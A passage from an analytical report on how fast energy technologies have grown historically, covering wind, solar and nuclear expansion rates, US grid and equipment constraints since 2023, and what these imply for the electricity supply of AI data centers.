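Wilson and colleagues fitted logistic curves to eight technologies: coal, gas and nuclear plants, Danish wind turbines, oil refineries, jet aircraft, cars and compact fluorescent bulbs. They measured each by its cumulative capacity, the total ever built. To compare a technology of the 1930s with one of the 1990s, they divided the curve's ceiling by the world's total energy use at the inflection point. They called the result the extent of growth and compared it with the duration, the time taken to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

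Technologies that grew for longer also grew larger, in a surprisingly regular way:

extent ∝ e^(0.15 × duration)

A technology that took ten years longer therefore ended up about 4.5 times as large relative to the energy system. When Wilson and colleagues plotted the scenarios on the same chart, technologies usually took longer to grow to a given extent than they had in the past. The duration for nuclear power worldwide was 19 years historically and more than 85 in the scenarios. A second climate model gave broadly similar results, so the slower growth was probably not specific to the first model. One possible explanation is that modelers limit how fast each technology may grow, to prevent unrealistic jumps, and set the limits too low over a whole century.

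The finding is weaker than it sounds. It rests on eight data points, as the researchers stressed, and the gap narrows when the comparison includes only power plants. The method also works only for technologies that have nearly finished growing, which excluded solar panels and, everywhere except Denmark, wind. A short duration can mean either that a technology grew fast or that it stopped growing early. Nuclear power's 19 years, for example, partly reflect how abruptly utilities stopped ordering reactors.

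Van Sluisveld (2015), in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2 °C scenarios*, lists several such comparisons, including Kramer and Haigh's, and warns that their conclusions are hard to compare because their methods and data differ.

### Wind and solar power in 60 countries

Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), reached the opposite conclusion about scenarios. They studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which account for 95 percent of the world's electricity. For each country where wind or solar had "taken off", which they defined as reaching 1 percent of supply, they fitted growth curves and checked whether the inflection point had passed. To their surprise, it had in most of them. The maximum growth rates below are percentages of a country's total electricity supply added per year. The figures for leading countries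 come from the team's own summary, The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*

| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Median country | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Fastest country | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| Upper end for large countries | 1.5% (UK) | 1.1% (Japan) |
| Global growth exceeded in half of 1.5°C scenarios | 1.3% | 1.4% |

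In a quarter of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, solar power worldwide grows by more than 3.3 percent of supply a year, three times the Japanese rate.

Part of the gap between small and large countries comes from averaging. A large country's growth rate is an average of its regions' rates, which rarely peak in the same year, so its peak is lower than its fastest region's. The effect is stronger for the world as a whole.

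Cherp and colleagues also tested whether countries that start late grow faster because they can buy cheaper equipment and copy others. They found no such effect, and solar even seemed to grow more slowly in latecomers. They suspect that whatever delayed these countries, such as weak institutions or poor finances, also slowed them once they began.

This looked like a firm limit in 2021, but China, a country of 1.4 billion people, has since exceeded it. The rise in Chinese solar output in 2025 equaled 3.2 percent of the country's total generation. A single year is not directly comparable with a peak fitted to many years, and developers were rushing to meet a deadline. But the average from 2022 to 2025 was still roughly 2.5 percent, more than twice the rate of Japan, the fastest country in the study.

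An older forecast was even less accurate. *Can we predict the future growth of renewables based on past trends?*, from POLET, a research network that includes Cherp, used an S-curve to extend global solar growth from 2000–2020. It projected that yearly additions would level off soon after 2030 at about 7 megawatts per terawatt-hour of world generation, or about 217 GW a year at the current generation of about 31,000 TWh. China alone installed 315 GW in 2025, or 10 megawatts per terawatt-hour of world generation. The forecast had seemed reasonable because it matched projections from BloombergNEF, an energy research company, and two IEA scenarios, but all of them relied on the same early data.

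### Nuclear or renewables: the dispute over the measure

Cao, Cohen and colleagues (2016) wrote in *China-U.S. cooperation to advance nuclear power* that low-carbon power had grown fastest during national nuclear programs. Their chart ranked countries by the electricity they added per person per year, which put Sweden and France first, and this choice of measure caused a public dispute.

Lovins, Palazzi and colleagues (2018), in *Relative deployment rates of renewable and nuclear power*, replied that renewables add output faster than nuclear power ever has. They worked at the Rocky Mountain Institute, an American research group that promotes renewables. They argued that a per-person measure might suit a comparison of countries, but not of technologies, because it depends on how many people live where the plants are. They also objected that the chart covered selected countries and left out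 both the years a nuclear program needs before its first reactor opens and the risk that a project fails. In absolute terms, renewables other than large dams passed the world's nuclear output in 2016, according to Solar Builder's *RMI* (2018).

Greentech Media's *The war over renewables versus nuclear* reports the response of Staffan Qvist, an energy consultant who defended the original chart. He argued that comparing China with France, which has about one-twentieth as many people, is meaningless without some adjustment for size. He also accused the Lovins team of choosing a 17-year period in which renewables were booming and nuclear construction was weak. He found that they had forgotten to divide a decade of generation by ten, which made some of their results ten times too high. Palazzi admitted the mistake but said the main findings did not depend on it.

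Redoing the comparison with newer figures shows how much the result depends on the choices made. Sweden, with 8.3 million people, increased its nuclear output from about 16 TWh in 1976 to 70 TWh in 1986. France had about 55 million people during its best decade. China's wind and solar output grew from about 225 TWh in 2015 to 2,300 TWh in 2025.

| Expansion | Years | Added per year | Added per person per year | Added per year, as share of total generation |
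|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, nuclear | 1976–86 | 5.4 TWh | 650 kWh | 4.8% |
| France, nuclear | 1979–89 | 26 TWh | 480 kWh | 8.2% |
| China, wind and solar | 2015–25 | 208 TWh | 150 kWh | 2.6% |
| China, wind and solar | 2025 only | 465 TWh | 330 kWh | 4.5% |

Sweden added electricity fastest per person, France as a share of its own system, and China in total. Over ten years, China added 39 times as much electricity as Sweden but less than a quarter as much per person. The period matters almost as much as the measure. China's result more than doubles when measured over 2025 alone, and France's share falls from 8 to about 7 percent if the decade starts with the Messmer plan in 1974.

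Lovins is right that neither the per-person figure nor the total isolates the effect of the technology. Comparing technologies within one country is a fairer test. In China in 2025, wind and solar output rose almost seven times as much as nuclear and hydropower output combined. Population can't explain that difference, though Chinese policy can explain some of it. Qvist is right about the national programs, since no country has yet built wind and solar power as fast for its size as France built reactors.

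*Can solar and wind ever match the rollout rates of nuclear power*, Ritchie's update in Sustainability by Numbers, supports both of them. Denmark added an average of 178 kWh of wind and solar power per person a year from 2013 to 2023. A few countries added more than 300 kWh per person a year in the last five years of that period, still well short of Sweden and France. Worldwide, however, solar and wind had each grown faster than nuclear did in the 1980s, even per person. The worldwide figures are better evidence about the technologies because they include the countries that built little of either.

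Ritchie also points out that electricity demand was rising quickly when Sweden and France built their reactors. Many rich countries have added wind and solar power while demand was flat, which may partly explain their slower rates.

### Famous programs and forgotten ones

Qvist and Brook extrapolated the per-person rates at which Sweden and France added nuclear power to the whole world. At those rates, reactors could replace all coal and gas power in less than a decade. After allowing for poorer economies and slower construction, they estimated it would take about three decades.

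An estimate of what a nuclear program usually achieves has to include the United States, Austria and Italy as well as Sweden and France, whose programs are well known because they succeeded. American utilities ordered far more reactors than either Sweden or France and cancelled more than 100. Austrian voters rejected a finished reactor in 1978, and it was never switched on. Italy closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987.

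Forecasters who remembered only Ireland and Chile, for example, would expect wind and solar to grow about three times as fast as they did in the median country.

A small number of cases creates a different problem for anyone who uses the record as a ceiling. If n past cases and the next one all come from the same distribution, the chance that the next one will be the fastest is:

1 ÷ (n + 1)

With three past expansions, that chance is 25 percent, so a record set by three countries is a poor upper limit. With the 31 countries where Cherp and colleagues found that solar had taken off, it is about 3 percent. But the formula assumes that conditions stay the same, and solar panels were much cheaper in 2025 than when most of those countries peaked. Neighboring countries also often share policies and suppliers, so 31 countries provide less information than 31 independent cases would.

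FREE Policy Briefs (2024) describes a study that estimates what would have happened in France without its nuclear program by comparing the country with a weighted average of Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Portugal and Germany. The researchers chose countries that resembled France before the oil crisis and, by their account, did not make a similar push for nuclear power afterward. This helps separate the effect of the program from changes that all these countries went through. However, Belgium has the largest weight and was getting more than half of its electricity from reactors by the late 1980s, so the comparison probably understates what reactors did for France. It also can't be used to estimate how likely another country is to start such a program.

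Including many countries deals with that question better, but some selection remains. Cherp and colleagues could measure a maximum growth rate only where wind or solar had taken off, and leaving out the other countries makes growth look faster than it usually is. They also had to leave out countries where growth was still accelerating, which makes it look slower. The second omission turned out to matter more for anyone who read the results as limits, because future record holders are likely to be among those countries.

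### From limits to probabilities

The newest studies estimate how likely each growth rate is. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, built a model called PROLONG from the records of more than 210 countries. They removed the erratic years before take-off. By 2023, wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90. They then simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each, in which the technology took off at different times and grew along curves with one or two bursts. They trained a machine-learning program on these worlds to relate the early records of a few countries to eventual global growth, then gave it the real records.

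To test the model, they let it see data only up to 2015 and asked for the shares of world electricity in 2023.

| Method | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| PROLONG, median (middle half of projections) | 7.8% (7.1–8.8%) | 4.8% (3.6–6.3%) |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential curve predicted more than twice as much solar power as the world got, and the logistic curve predicted less than a third of the actual amount. PROLONG was much closer, although the actual wind share fell just below its middle range. The test somewhat favors PROLONG, because Jakhmola and colleagues tried several versions of it and kept the best performer for each technology.

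For 2030 the median projection is 13.4 percent of world electricity from onshore wind and 12.3 percent from solar. In 2023 more than 130 countries pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030, which would need about 16 percent from onshore wind and 19 percent from solar. Those shares are near the 95th percentile of the projections, so under the model the pledge has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of being met. A probability is more useful to a planner than a verdict of feasible or infeasible, because it can be updated as evidence arrives.

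The solar projection may already be too low. To reach the median, solar's share of world electricity has to rise by one percentage point a year. Because total generation is also growing, solar output must rise each year by about 1.3 percent of world generation. China's solar output alone rose by 1.1 percent of world generation in 2025. Kramer and Haigh expected growth to become linear at about 1 percent of the world's primary energy. Solar supplied about that share in 2023, but Jakhmola and colleagues found that its growth was still accelerating.

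In individual countries, growth usually stops accelerating sooner. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, find that acceleration typically ends when wind or solar reaches about 3 percent of generation. Growth then stays fairly steady for a long period, with bursts and pauses, at a "cruising speed" of about 0.7 percentage points a year. This speed varies widely between countries. For solar, the middle half of countries range from 0.3 to 1.9 points a year. The bursts often follow policy changes. Jewell, Cherp and colleagues, in *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action*, add that political backlash and policy reversals can slow growth again.

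*Rethinking S-curves* also concludes that peak growth in the leading countries is a reliable upper bound on world growth. That is plausible, because the world average can't exceed the growth rate of the fastest country. But the bound holds only until a new leader sets a higher record, as China did after 2021.

All of these models carry forward the demand and policies of the past two or three decades. Jakhmola and colleagues acknowledge that PROLONG cannot anticipate sudden breaks such as a geopolitical crisis, and France's nuclear program followed exactly such a break. French reactors gained almost 6 percentage points of the country's generation a year from 1979 to 1989, about eight times the cruising speed of wind and solar. A forecaster can allow for both kinds of growth by weighting them:

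expected growth = p × crisis rate + (1 − p) × ordinary rate

If p, the chance of a French-style program, is 10 percent, expected growth is 0.1 × 5.8 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 1.2 points a year. The most likely outcome is still 0.7 points, but the small chance of such a program raises the average by about 70 percent. Famous cases help to estimate the growth rate in a crisis, but estimating p requires a count that also includes countries that faced a similar crisis and did not respond as France did.

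## The United States since 2023: the current pace and which earlier conditions remain

American utilities expect electricity use to grow faster over the next few years than in any decade since the 1960s. So far, use has grown less than half as fast as they forecast. Developers are connecting more new capacity than at any time since the gas boom, but most of it is solar panels and batteries, which add little energy relative to their capacity.

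### Forecasts and outcomes

*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues 2025), written for the consulting firm Grid Strategies, adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators filed with federal regulators. It projects that electricity use will grow 5.7 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, or 32 percent in total. The expected five-year increase in peak load rose from 24 GW in the 2022 filings to 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure.

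The forecast is probably too high. Market analysts, including one who worked from expected chip shipments, doubt that data centers will need much more than 65 GW of additional power by 2030, and only a few utilities had allowed for shortages of plants and lines. The forecast of energy use looks even less plausible than the forecast of peak load. Together they imply that new customers will draw, on average, 96 percent of what they draw at the peak. The utility Dominion measured 82 percent for large data centers in Virginia, and most other customers' use varies much more. The system now averages about 500 GW. Removing the 25 GW of doubtful data centers and assuming 80 percent for all new load gives:

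(166 − 25) GW × 0.80 = 113 average gigawatts, or 23 percent more by 2030

That is about 4 percent a year instead of 5.7.

The actual figures below come from the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) and from EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (TWh) | 4,309 | 4,425 | 4,539 (forecast) | 4,595 (forecast) |
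| Growth in generation | – | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Growth in sales to customers | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.2% (first half) | – |

If EIA's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, reaching the utilities' total for 2030 would require growth of 8.3 percent a year over the following three years, close to the pace of the 1950s.

Weather explains much of the variation from year to year. In the first half of 2026, sales to commercial customers, which include data centers, rose 3.3 percent, while sales to households fell slightly. A hot summer raised total consumption in the third quarter to 4 percent above its level a year earlier, according to the October edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

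EIA has also revised its forecasts. In late 2025 it cut its forecast for 2026 from 4,382 to 4,327 TWh because large customers were connecting more slowly than expected, especially in Texas, Utility Dive reported. By November 2026 it expected almost 4,390 TWh, slightly more than before the cut. These figures exclude most factories' own power plants. In September 2026, EIA expected electricity use to grow about 2 percent in each of 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). In November it expected more of the growth in 2026 and less in 2027, but almost the same total over the two years.

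A popular comparison of growth rates makes the gap between data centers and the grid look larger than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites the insurance broker Howden's estimate that power to data centers has grown 19 percent a year since 2000, and grid capacity only 2 percent. Data centers took up about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so 19 percent growth in their power use adds demand equal to about 1 percent of grid capacity a year.

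### What the new plants can produce

The table shows changes in capacity, net of retirements, calculated from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). The last column gives the estimated effect of the 2025 changes on generation over a full year, based on national capacity factors. The totals include small changes in other sources.

| Source | 2024 (GW) | 2025 (GW) | January–April 2026 (GW) | Capacity factor | Yearly output of the 2025 change (TWh) |
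|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | +31.5 | +27.7 | +9.0 | 24% | +58 |
| Batteries | +11.0 | +15.8 | +5.4 | – | 0 |
| Wind | +4.7 | +6.2 | +1.8 | 34% | +18 |
| Gas | −1.1 | +5.7 | +3.1 | 58% | +29 |
| Nuclear | +1.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 91% | +1 |
| Coal and oil | −5.0 | −4.9 | −1.2 | 48% (coal) | −18 |
| Total | +41.2 | +50.4 | +18.2 | | +88 |

The 50 GW added in 2025 can therefore supply an average of about 10 GW, or 2 percent of American generation. This estimate is high, because some of the new gas plants will run only at peak times.

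Generation rose by 116 TWh in 2025, and new plants supplied only part of the increase. Solar farms produced 34 percent more than in 2024, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and wind account for record 17% of US electricity generation*, but owners of old coal plants also ran them more. Gas had become 56 percent more expensive, so gas plants produced 53 TWh less, EIA reports, while the country burned about 10 percent more coal. Coal-fired output then fell 11 percent in the first half of 2026, while output from large solar farms rose 22 percent, according to Electrek.

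Developers added 53 GW of new generating capacity in 2025, before subtracting retirements. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) calls this the most since 2002 and reports plans for another 86 GW in 2026. Developers usually add less than they plan. In 2025 they added 83 percent of the 64 GW they had expected, as reported in EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025). In 2024 they added less than 53 GW, though in the middle of that year they had expected almost 63 GW, based on figures in EIA's *U.S. power grid added 20.2 GW of generating capacity* (2024).

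In the first half of 2026, developers completed 11.5 GW of solar, 8.2 GW of batteries, 5.5 GW of wind and 2.7 GW of gas, according to Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar*. Meeting the full-year plan would take another 58 GW in six months. A more likely total for the year is about 70 GW. By November, EIA expected solar to grow by 31 GW in 2026 and wind by 10 GW. Battery operators planned to add about 22 GW that year, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Gas developers planned about 6 GW.

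The 2026 additions would beat the record of 58 GW set in 2002, of which 57 GW was gas, according to Modern Power Systems. But at today's capacity factors, the 2026 plants would supply about 14 GW on average, while the gas plants added in 2002 could have supplied 33 GW.

Batteries make more difference at the peak. If planners count the batteries added in 2025 at full capacity, and use Epoch AI's rough adjustments to count gas at 80 percent and solar at 20 percent, the year's additions minus the closed coal and oil plants come to about 21 GW of new firm capacity. Meeting the utilities' forecast would require 33 GW a year, before any reserve margin. Most of the 21 GW is also batteries, which can't power a data center through the night.

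### How long each step takes

| Step | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a power plant | under 20 months (2005) | 55 months (2023) |
| Building a long transmission line | – | about 10 years |
| Receiving a large gas turbine | about 2 years (around 2020) | 5 years or more for new orders (2025) |
| Receiving a large transformer | about 6 months (before 2022) | up to 2 years |
| Training an electrician or line worker | about 4 years | about 4 years |

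The wait to connect to the grid is long partly because each project's costs depend on whether other projects go ahead. If five solar farms split a $50 million upgrade equally, each owes $10 million. If two withdraw, the others owe almost $17 million each, which may drive out another. The grid operator has to repeat its studies after each withdrawal. Developers have also filed several requests for each plant they expect to build, because a place in the queue used to cost little. In 2023 federal regulators told grid operators to study projects in groups, charge larger deposits and meet deadlines.

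US companies finished 322 miles of high-voltage lines (345 kilovolts or more) in 2023 and 888 miles in 2024, according to Wilson and colleagues. A Department of Energy study found that the country needs about 5,000 miles a year, even without the recent growth in electricity demand. Chinese grid companies built about 29,500 miles in 2025, though that count includes lines as low as 220 kilovolts.

Gas turbines are scarce because only three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi) make most of the large ones. By 2025 a new combined-cycle plant cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt, about twice what one cost during the gas boom, adjusted for inflation. Developers completed only three such projects in the first half of 2026, but the gas capacity under development grew 62 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's *America's Electricity Generation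 Capacity 2026 Update* (2026).

The number of skilled workers can't grow much faster than apprentices qualify, and data centers compete with power plants for electricians. Rob Gramlich, president of Grid Strategies, told Fortune that after about 25 years of slow growth, utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

These delays overlap if a developer orders a turbine and transformers while waiting for a grid connection. Ordering early requires large deposits on equipment for a plant that may never be connected, so developers with little money have to finish one step before paying for the next.

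### A model of equipment shortages

In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) tried to estimate how much the shortage of electrical equipment will slow the growth of the American power system. They studied transformers, the inverters and converters that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and the backup power supplies in data centers. They measured the capacity of this equipment in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which are roughly equivalent to gigawatts. Power passes through several transformers on its way to a customer, so each new gigawatt of generating capacity requires several GVA of equipment.

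The model works in four steps.

1. It estimates the equipment that new plants and customers will need each year and adds replacements for old equipment, based on how long each type lasts.
2. It converts the equipment into materials. An ordinary transformer contains about 66 tons of copper per GVA, and a data center transformer about 280.
3. It estimates how much of each material American manufacturers of this equipment can obtain, from data on production and trade.
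4. It divides the materials among the types of equipment, giving transformers priority. Whatever the manufacturers can't make is the shortage.

Yao and Dvorkin used materials because manufacturers keep their production capacity secret.

| Scenario | Shortage in 2030 (GVA) | Share of equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 120 | 16% |
| High growth | 270 | 29% |
| High growth, equipment wears out sooner | 274 | 29% |
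| High growth, 6.75% more copper | 247 | 26% |
| High growth, 70% less material from less reliable trading partners | 343 | 36% |
| High growth, existing transformers carry more power | 194 | 22% |

Shortages begin in 2027, when copper runs out, and steel and nickel are almost fully used by 2030. Even with moderate growth, manufacturers meet only half of the demand for data center transformers in 2027. Transformers as a whole run short only in 2030 and only with high growth, but Yao and Dvorkin point out that this is partly because transformers are given priority.

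The model identifies vulnerable equipment better than it predicts the size of the shortage. With moderate growth, the equipment needed nearly doubles, from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, and this jump starts the shortage. The copper figures are hard to reconcile. In the high-growth scenario, manufacturers make 632 GVA of transformers in 2030, which would contain about 42,000 tons of copper, but the study puts the copper in all such equipment that year at 9,200 tons. The two estimates may count different things. Either amount is a small part of the more than 1.5 million tons of copper that the United States uses each year, so transformer makers could probably outbid other buyers if copper were the only constraint. The model leaves out factory space and trained workers, which are harder to obtain quickly.

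### The six conditions compared

| Condition | United States, 1945–73 | France, 1974–90 | China, 2002–15 | United States since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured recovery of costs | Strong | Strong | Fairly strong, weaker when coal was expensive | Strong for regulated utilities, weak for merchant generators |
| Large repeat buyer | Weak, but few suppliers | Strong | Fairly strong | Partial: a few technology companies |
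| Supplier capacity and repeated designs | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong for solar and batteries, weak for turbines and transformers |
| Quick siting and permits | Strong | Strong | Strong, often without permission | Weak, especially for lines |
| Cheap long-term capital | Strong | Strong | Strong | Plentiful but not cheap |
| Confidence in future demand | Strong | Strong at first | Strong at first | High but disputed |

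All three earlier expansions had reliable suppliers, quick approval and cheap capital. The gas boom around 2000 also had ready suppliers, fairly quick permits and willing lenders. The United States today doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, though the ratings behind this comparison are rough.

Regulated utilities can still recover their costs, and they are spending heavily. S&P Global (2026) expects investment by the main electric utilities to rise from $81 billion in 2025 to $108 billion in 2026. Much of that pays for replacing and strengthening the grid. But the American Public Power Association found that companies other than utilities own 89 percent of the generating capacity under development. Most of these companies need a contract or high market prices to recover their costs.

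Technology companies come closest to a large repeat buyer. Amazon plans to be the main customer of a proposed gas plant in Texas with a capacity of 7.6 GW, more than EDF connected in its best year. But the companies compete with one another and buy from many developers, so their orders don't give a manufacturer the single design and steady schedule that EDF did.

A few companies now account for much of the expected growth in demand, whereas confidence in the 1950s rested on millions of households buying appliances. These companies replace their chips after about five years and can install the next generation elsewhere, while a gas plant lasts 30 years or more. They are very confident in their own demand, but that helps only if they accept some of the risk that it falls short.

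### Contracts, tariffs and on-site plants

A long contract can give a merchant generator much of the security that regulation once gave a utility. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led its owner, Constellation, to spend about $1.6 billion on restarting it. Banks lend more readily against a contract with Microsoft than against a forecast of electricity prices. Technology companies can also pay deposits for turbines, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand.

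Utilities are seeking similar commitments through special tariffs, the prices and terms that state regulators approve for one class of customer. In 2025 Ohio's regulators required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests for connection fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. More than half had probably been speculative, and screening those out helps planners as much as the guaranteed payments do.

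Twelve years is still short compared with the life of the equipment. Suppose a utility spends $2.5 billion on a plant and lines for one data center and recovers it in equal amounts over 30 years. If the customer leaves after 12 years, the utility still has 60 percent, or $1.5 billion, to recover. Other customers must cover it unless the contract includes an exit fee or another data center takes over the load.

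Some companies avoid the grid by building their own plants. Wilson and colleagues report that only 9 percent of the planned data centers tracked by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie include on-site generation, but these make up a third of the planned capacity. One planned data center in Pennsylvania would have 4.5 GW of gas-fired generation. Some states now require large data centers to bring their own power, according to Arshad.

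On-site plants avoid the connection queue but not the turbine shortage, so many companies use smaller turbines and engines, which manufacturers can deliver sooner but which use more fuel. If they burn 9 million British thermal units per megawatt-hour instead of the 6.5 million of a new combined-cycle plant, a data center that uses one gigawatt pays about $77 million more a year at 2025 gas prices. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars of equipment at the site, but almost no other customer would find it worth paying. The owner also needs spare units to cover breakdowns, a need that a grid connection would largely remove.

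Federal orders could lead to better use of the existing grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked federal regulators to write common rules for connecting large loads, with faster studies for customers that agree to use less when power is short. In December the regulators ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, to write rules for data centers located beside power plants. Average U.S. load is about 60 percent of its peak, so a customer that can switch off or use its own generators for a few hours when demand peaks may not need a new plant immediately. The gain is temporary, because growing load eventually uses up the spare capacity at other hours too.

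Public lending addresses a less pressing problem, the cost of borrowing. In late 2025 the Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion for the Three Mile Island restart and guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing to replace transmission lines owned by AEP. Cutting the interest rate on a 30-year, $1 billion loan from 6 to 5 percent saves $7.6 million a year, about a tenth of the payments. The saving matters for reactors and transmission lines, but it doesn't get turbines built any sooner. Loans to turbine and transformer factories might speed up production, because the factories' owners worry about whether orders will last.

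### Voters, household bills and idle plants

Arshad reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Such measures mostly appear where opponents have already organized, so the results overstate the opposition. But a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania that summer found that 61 percent of adults opposed new data centers in their area.

Electricity bills are a large part of the reason. The average residential price was 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and is expected to reach 18.2 cents in 2026, an increase of 10 percent. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices by almost 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50 percent of a household bill, so that increase would eventually raise a bill by 6 to 10 percent. In the four grids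 Feng and You studied, data centers paid $3.1 billion of the $8.3 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

Prices suggest a shortage in only some regions. EIA expected the average wholesale price in PJM, which serves the largest cluster of data centers, to rise 41 percent in 2026, partly because of weather. It expected prices to fall 23 percent in the Pacific Northwest and change little in most other regions. A data center can even lower prices for everyone if it pays for its own equipment and helps cover the existing grid's fixed costs, just as new plants lowered prices before 1970.

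Communities may also accept data centers in return for tax revenue, as French villages did with reactors. Data centers already pay a large part of the taxes in Loudoun County, Virginia. Residents of neighboring counties also face higher power prices and new transmission lines but receive none of that revenue.

Utilities and manufacturers also remember earlier surpluses. If utilities build gas plants at $2,000 per kilowatt to serve the 25 GW of data center demand that Wilson and colleagues doubt, and that demand never appears, they will have spent $50 billion on unneeded plants. Turbine makers face a greater risk, because a new factory can pay for itself only if orders continue for years. They have expanded cautiously and raised prices, which makes sense for them but slows everyone else.

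### Missing permission or missing factories?

People who see the obstacles as mainly institutional can point to how much developers have built despite them. Battery capacity grew 70 percent a year for three years, although almost none existed in 2019. Investors have plenty of money. A solar farm that takes a year to install may wait several years for a connection, and better rules could shorten that wait without any new factories. On this view, utilities will regain their skills once they have steady work, and voters will object less when data centers pay their full costs. The consulting firm ICF expects 445 GW of new capacity by 2030, mostly solar and storage (Howland 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). That would require nearly 90 GW a year.

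Those who see a lasting loss reply that permission is useless without equipment and skilled workers. At Flamanville 3, for example, EDF had political support but had lost most of its experienced workers. American companies lost much of their capacity to build turbines, transformers and transmission lines during two decades of flat demand, and other countries now compete for what remains. Public consent may be even harder to recover. In the 1950s most people welcomed new power lines because they expected cheaper electricity and an easier life at home, but many now see new lines as serving someone else's data centers.

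Texas offers a partial test of whether rules are the only obstacle to adding power quickly, because it connects plants quickly and its government favors gas plants and batteries. In the first half of 2026, it added 3.1 GW of batteries but only 1.2 GW of gas. The scarcity of turbines probably explains much of the difference, although gas plants also take longer to build and investors worry about future prices. Large customers face delays even in Texas, which had paused new data center connections by September 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The consulting firm Ascend Analytics expects more than 80 percent of the new large loads seeking a connection in the state to lack matching generation in 2030, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026).

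The institutional explanation therefore fits solar panels and batteries well, because factories can already supply them. The loss of industrial capacity better explains the slow growth of gas and nuclear power, at least until about 2030. Both explanations apply to transmission. The lost capacity could be rebuilt, since orders revived such industries in the past and technology companies can afford to order years ahead. But they would have to commit to buying equipment for the 2030s while their own forecasts for 2030 still differ by tens of gigawatts.

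## Applying the historical rates to AI: the calculations and the dispute

Epoch AI has used the history of American electricity supply to support first a cautious forecast and later an optimistic one. In its 2024 study of scaling, it doubted that even heavy spending could make supply grow much faster than it had in the past or than the most ambitious utilities planned. To be conservative, it assumed that data centers would get no more power than utilities and analysts were forecasting.

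American data centers of all kinds then had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15 percent growth a year they would reach 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI had at the end of 2023. If the largest company held a third of the 30 GW and devoted 80 percent of its share to one training run, the run could use:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 = 8 GW

Epoch AI estimates that if training computation keeps growing fourfold a year, a training run in 2030 would need about 6 GW, so there would be just enough power.

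The 30 GW figure now looks too low. AI data centers worldwide had that much capacity by late 2025, and half to three-quarters of it was probably in the United States, which puts American AI at 15 to 22 GW. A ceiling based on utility forecasts is also unstable, because the five-year increase in peak load that American utilities expected rose sevenfold between their 2022 and 2025 filings.

By December 2025 Epoch AI was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, partly because it attributed the two flat decades to weak demand. Ostrovsky (2026), also writing for Epoch AI, concludes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that supply will "probably" keep up. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because two decades of flat demand don't show whether supply can grow fast.

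CSIS still considers electricity the tightest limit on American computing. Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them. If that is right, connection times will be a better guide to the next few years than the growth of national generation.

In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked for a national goal of adding 100 GW of generating capacity a year, comparing the 429 GW that China added in 2024 with 51 GW in the United States. Adding 100 GW would expand the existing American fleet by 7.7 percent, close to the 7.2 percent a year at which capacity grew in the 1960s. How much electricity the new capacity would supply depends on which types of power plant developers build.

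| What the 100 GW consists of | Average gigawatts | Share of US generation |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the net additions of 2025 | 20 | 4% |
| Solar only | 24 | 5% |
| Gas only | 58 | 12% |
| Nuclear only | 91 | 18% |

The United States could therefore meet OpenAI's target and still add energy more slowly than it did in the 1950s. We also can't infer what American companies can build from China's additions, because China has factories, state banks and grid companies that the United States lacks. According to Lehane's letter, OpenAI's own five-year building plans would need about 20 percent of the existing US workforce in trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics, so finding enough workers could be difficult.

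### AI's power use and its growth

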